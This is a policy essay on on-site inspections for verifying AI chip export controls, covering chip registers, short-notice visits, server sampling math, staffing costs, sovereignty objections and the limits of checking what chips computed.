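| 1. Keep a chip register and work out the expected count | All year | Visitors to Megaspeed found chips in place, but the company had reportedly imported more |
| 2. Choose the site using outside evidence | Weeks before | Inspectors in Iraq saw little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha |
| 3. Give notice of the site in hours | Two hours before entry | Soviet hosts had three months to disinfect their laboratories |
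| 4. Freeze movements and watch the exits | Before naming the site | An Iraqi convoy left by the back gate while inspectors argued at the front |
| 5. Draw the sample on the spot | On arrival | A Supermicro auditor allegedly received the host's own photos and videos |
| 6. Test the identity of running machines | Days 1 to 3 | Brokers allegedly relabeled dummy servers with a hair dryer |
| 7. Reconcile the count with outside records | Day 3 | McKesson & Robbins' papers agreed because the same conspirators had written them |
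| 8. Seal stored servers and check the rest remotely | From day 3 | A server shipped to Malaysia turned up in Shanghai |
| 9. Send a second team | Within two weeks | Auditors in Gujarat reported only about a third of violations |
| 10. Set deadlines for explaining gaps | 2 to 30 days | BIS let 76 checks in China and Hong Kong run past their deadlines |

### Before the visit

A useful register lists each chip's identity, the server that holds it, its owner, its building, and whether it is running, in storage, under repair or scrapped. Delivery figures should come from the maker. Suppose the maker delivered 6,420 servers to one data center, which then returned 95, sold 60 and scrapped 15. The expected count is 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips.

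Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send an inventory, a map of its racks and the names and credentials of its representatives before each inspection. Checking credentials is a good safeguard against people like Sun, who allegedly met the BIS officer under a false name. But if inspectors request one building's rack map, the host learns where they are going. Every site should instead file these documents once and update them each quarter, so that inspectors don't have to request them.

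The agency can then compare the register with evidence that the operator does not control. At ten kilowatts each, 6,250 servers need 62.5 megawatts at full load, plus power for cooling, and the power company can say whether the building gets that much. Satellite images can also help because large data centers have distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones.

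Outside evidence can confirm that a site of this size is real, but it would not reveal a small diversion. If 125 servers were missing, the site's power load would fall by 1.25 megawatts, or 2 percent, which could easily pass for an ordinary change in the customers' work. The building that received them would be far too small for a satellite to pick out.

Public information shows who owns AI chips more often than it shows which buildings hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located only about 15 percent of them in specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. A register would therefore have to start from sales records and require owners to declare which buildings hold their chips.

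Most visits should go to sites where the records disagree, or where many new servers have been in storage for months. The agency should choose perhaps a third of its visits at random. Those random visits would show how common violations are among ordinary operators, which the published results of end-use checks can't show. They would also stop operators from assuming that tidy paperwork keeps inspectors away. The agency should also choose at random which inspectors go.

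The agency could give the host government two days' notice of a visit, so that it can arrange visas, and name the building two hours before the team enters, as at centrifuge plants. Large data centers have staff on duty at all hours, so someone can let the team in. Short notice helps much less with catching forbidden computing jobs, because a host can stop them in minutes.

### The first hours on site

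Inspectors should be at every exit before the host learns which site they will inspect. They have to stop arrivals as well as departures, because a host who is 125 servers short needs only three trucks to bring in the missing ones. Deliveries can wait outside, and failed parts can go into a locked cage until the count is over. The freeze on movement also has to cover any other sites the operator has.

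The team leader then gives the operator a new random number and asks for a signature on it from every running chip within 15 minutes. The team compares the signatures from all the operator's sites with the register to find missing chips and any identity that appears twice.

This sweep covers nearly every chip in minutes. But some servers may not have the feature turned on and others could be relaying their replies, so the team still has to test a random sample by hand. The inspector and the host can draw the sample together once the freeze is in place.

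### Testing about 150 servers

Suppose the agency wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false server if 2 percent of them are false. Two percent of 6,250 is 125, so the sample-size formula gives

6,250 × (1 − 0.05^(1/125)) ≈ 148.01

Rounding up gives 149 tests, or about 150. With a shortage of 125 servers, an average of three of the 150 would be false. If all 150 pass, the inspector can report that a shortage that large is unlikely, but not that every server is genuine.

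Two percent may be too large a loss to allow. The 125 servers, including their 1,000 chips, are worth about $44 million, and if the chips are H100s, they exceed the threshold that BIS now treats as significant computing power. With 150 tests, the agency would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 94 servers. It would need 197 tests for a 95 percent chance.

With four servers in a rack, the 150 would be spread over about 145 racks. The inspector should still go to each of them rather than save walking by testing 38 whole racks (152 servers). A host could put all his false servers together in about 31 of the 1,563 racks, and the chance of picking one of those racks would be only about 54 percent.

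For each server, the test goes like this:

1. The operator moves the customer's work to another machine.
2. The inspector goes to the rack and checks the server's position and label against the register.
3. The operator disconnects the server from the network and from its own disks.
4. The inspector starts it from her own drive and asks all eight chips to sign a new random number.
5. She loads large tables of numbers from the drive, gives each chip a different timed calculation and watches a power meter.
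6. She records the result, clears the memory and hands the server back.

One or two genuine servers may fail to start, and the inspector should retest those or move their chips to a working machine. But if the team finds a replica, it should keep the freeze in place and extend the testing, because one replica in a random sample probably means there are many more.

### Staff and hours

The estimates in this table assume that each test takes 90 minutes and that a pair of inspectors can test three servers at once, or two an hour. Four pairs would need just under 19 hours each, which leaves some time in three working days for failures and extra tests.

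| Task | Assumption | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the register and outside evidence | 2 analysts for 3 days | 48 |
| Traveling | 17 people, 16 hours each for the round trip | 272 |
| Testing servers | 8 people for 3 days | 192 |
| Watching exits | 2 exits, one person at each for 72 hours | 144 |
| Checking records and interviewing staff | 2 people for 3 days | 48 |
| Leading the team | 1 person for 3 days | 24 |
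| Writing and reviewing the report | Several people | 60 |
| Second visit | 4 people for 1 day, plus travel | 96 |
| Total | | 884 |

At $150 an hour, the staff would cost about $133,000. Flights and hotels at $4,000 a person would bring the total to roughly $217,000, or about 0.01% of the $2.2 billion that the servers are worth.

The length of a test affects the total most, because every extra day keeps the whole team at the site. If a test took twice as long, the total would be about 1,300 hours. Cameras could save about 240 hours by replacing the six people who watch the exits in shifts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data center's existing fences and cameras are probably good enough for watching its gates, provided the inspectors can monitor them too. The inspectors would also have to control the recordings, or the host could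 edit them.

Seventeen people is more than all the officers BIS had abroad in 2024. One hundred such inspections a year would take about 52 full-time staff, and BIS would need to hire people who can test servers.

Avellar and Grunewald prefer to rely on private companies because BIS has so few staff. BIS could accredit independent auditors, but no such system exists yet. If BIS creates one, auditors should be assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Letting exporters inspect their own customers would be cheaper but would repeat the arrangement that failed at Supermicro.

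### Gaps, seals and the second visit

Suppose the sweep and the floor count find 6,180 servers running and 45 in storage or under repair, which leaves 25, worth about $9 million, unaccounted for. The operator may have sold them, or sent them out for repair and forgotten to record it. The random sample would include only about one of the 45 idle servers, and idle servers are the easiest to fake, so the inspector should draw another ten from among them and then seal all 45. The running servers need seals less because they can answer timed signals every day.

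Avellar and Grunewald suggest that between visits, BIS ask the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They note that owners already remove chips to replace them, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an owner of 50,000 chips would replace 225 a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than timed signals. CSET's caution seems right for countries near China. A courier can fly from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur in well under a day, so a smuggler's customer in China could return the chip in time. Requiring ten chips at once or shortening the deadline would make this harder.

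The second team should arrive unannounced within two weeks and test about 30 servers. Some should be servers that the first team passed, to check its work, and others should be ones it never tested.

The operator should have 48 hours to show the inspectors any missing server that it says is nearby, and ten working days to produce evidence from a third party, such as a repair company's receipt. After 30 days, the case should go automatically to an official outside the inspection team, who must either close it with written reasons or begin listing the operator. These periods are judgment calls, but they are much shorter than the 120 days that can pass before BIS begins moving a company to the Entity List when its government blocks a check. New deliveries should stop on the day inspectors find a server missing, which reportedly did not happen in the Taiwanese case.

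Until the operator explains the gap, inspectors should report "25 servers not found." Calling the servers diverted would repeat the mistake governments made with Iraq's anthrax, when they assumed that unaccounted-for stocks still existed.

### Trade secrets and customer data

Operators have good reason to worry about strangers plugging drives into their servers, which may hold customers' medical records or an AI model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Inspectors don't need any of this data to count chips. The operator can clear each server and unplug its disks before the test, and the inspector can bring two identical sets of equipment so that the host can take one apart. Managed access can protect whatever else is in the room.

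The register is sensitive because it would show competitors how many chips each company has and where. The agency would have to store it securely, and inspectors should carry only the part for the site they are visiting.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. Limiting inspections to the largest clusters makes sense for a treaty on training the most powerful models, because that training takes an enormous number of chips. The same limit would work poorly for export checks, because a smuggler could spread purchases over many small sites.

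### Downtime

The 150 tests would take 225 server-hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the operator would lose about $5,400 in income. Only 12 servers would be out of service at once, and operators of large clusters already need spares for breakdowns.

The disruption could be much greater if the inspector interrupts a training run in which thousands of chips work in step, because losing one server can stall the rest. The operator should be able to save the run's progress, swap in a spare and continue. Doing this safely may take more than two hours, so the inspector could let the operator finish while she watches the server she has drawn. The three-day freeze on deliveries would probably cause more trouble at a site still under construction.

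### Sovereignty

Governments have long disliked foreign inspectors. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) answers that governments already monitor private businesses continuously. American meat producers, for example, can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. But those inspectors work for the producers' own government. Malaysia would have more reason to object to an American officer arriving at a data center there on two hours' notice, particularly since UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq helped American intelligence eavesdrop.

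Consent in advance would make this easier. A buyer could accept short-notice visits in its purchase contract, and its government could accept them in an agreement that lets a local official accompany the team without learning the address early. Inspectors from a neutral body would be less provocative than BIS officers. A country that refused could still buy chips, but only as many as it could account for by other means. Limiting sales this way would work best while American chips are hard to replace.

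*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly when they want to. Export checks could serve as that system, but unlike export controls, a treaty between rivals would also require the United States to admit inspectors to its own data centers.

### Cost compared with remote checks

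One hundred inspections at $217,000 each would cost about $22 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that time chips' replies, plus less than $1 million to develop the software. The servers would also cover every connected chip, not just those at 100 sites. Tavenner reports that CSET likewise found that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar.

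Timed signals only produce leads and miss unplugged servers, so it makes sense to use them at every site and save the 17-person visits for sites that are very large, give suspicious replies or come up in the lottery. Smaller sites need fewer people. For example, if a warehouse claims to hold 500 unplugged servers, two inspectors with a suitable power supply could test 20 of them in about two days. If half of the servers were fake, the inspectors would almost certainly find a replica.

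### Why counting chips does not show what they computed

Even if every server passes, the inspector can't tell whether the 50,000 chips spent the past month forecasting the weather or training a model that a treaty forbids. Attestation can confirm which chip is responding now but not what it computed earlier.

Under the November rule, inspectors mostly need to find out who the customers were. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit in which a cloud provider calculates each customer's computing by multiplying the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed they used, the seconds they ran and the number of chips. One thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 percent of it for 30 days, would do about 10²⁴ operations. An inspector can add up the totals for all customers and compare the sum with the site's electricity use. If the bills account for 60 percent of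 the chips' time and the power readings suggest that 90 percent were busy, someone used about 30 percent of the chips' time without being billed.

A provider can falsify the name on a bill more easily than the total. A Chinese company could also rent through shell companies or spread its work over several unrelated providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

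A rule on the calculations themselves is harder to verify. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared work was what the developer said and complied with the rules, and checking that there was no undeclared work, either on known chips or in hidden data centers. One way to check declared training is to rerun parts of it:

1. During training, the developer saves its data, its program and the unfinished model at regular intervals.
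2. It immediately gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record later.
3. The inspector picks some intervals at random.
4. A small cluster that both sides guard reruns those intervals and compares the results with the saved ones.
5. Sensors on the main cluster show whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time.

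A 90-day training run has 2,160 one-hour intervals. If the developer lied about 5 percent of them, rerunning 60 at random would catch at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time. A guarded cluster a tenth the size of the original would need 600 hours, or 25 days, to rerun those 60 intervals. The fifth step is essential because a developer could truthfully declare an innocent run and train the forbidden model on the same chips in between.

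Several parts of this don't work reliably yet. The same calculation can give slightly different answers on different machines, so the inspector needs a margin for error that a cheating developer can't exploit. A developer could also write a program that passes the rerun while secretly doing something else. Power readings are hard to interpret in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI and other work. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to evade the methods that rely on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

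The methods that rely on people could start sooner. Whistleblower programs need little technology, and they work better when a violation takes many accomplices. They could also help with ordinary chip counts, since Sun allegedly told his associates that staging the August 2025 audit would take about 100 people. If an agency had offered a reward and a safe way to report, any of them could have revealed that the servers were fake.
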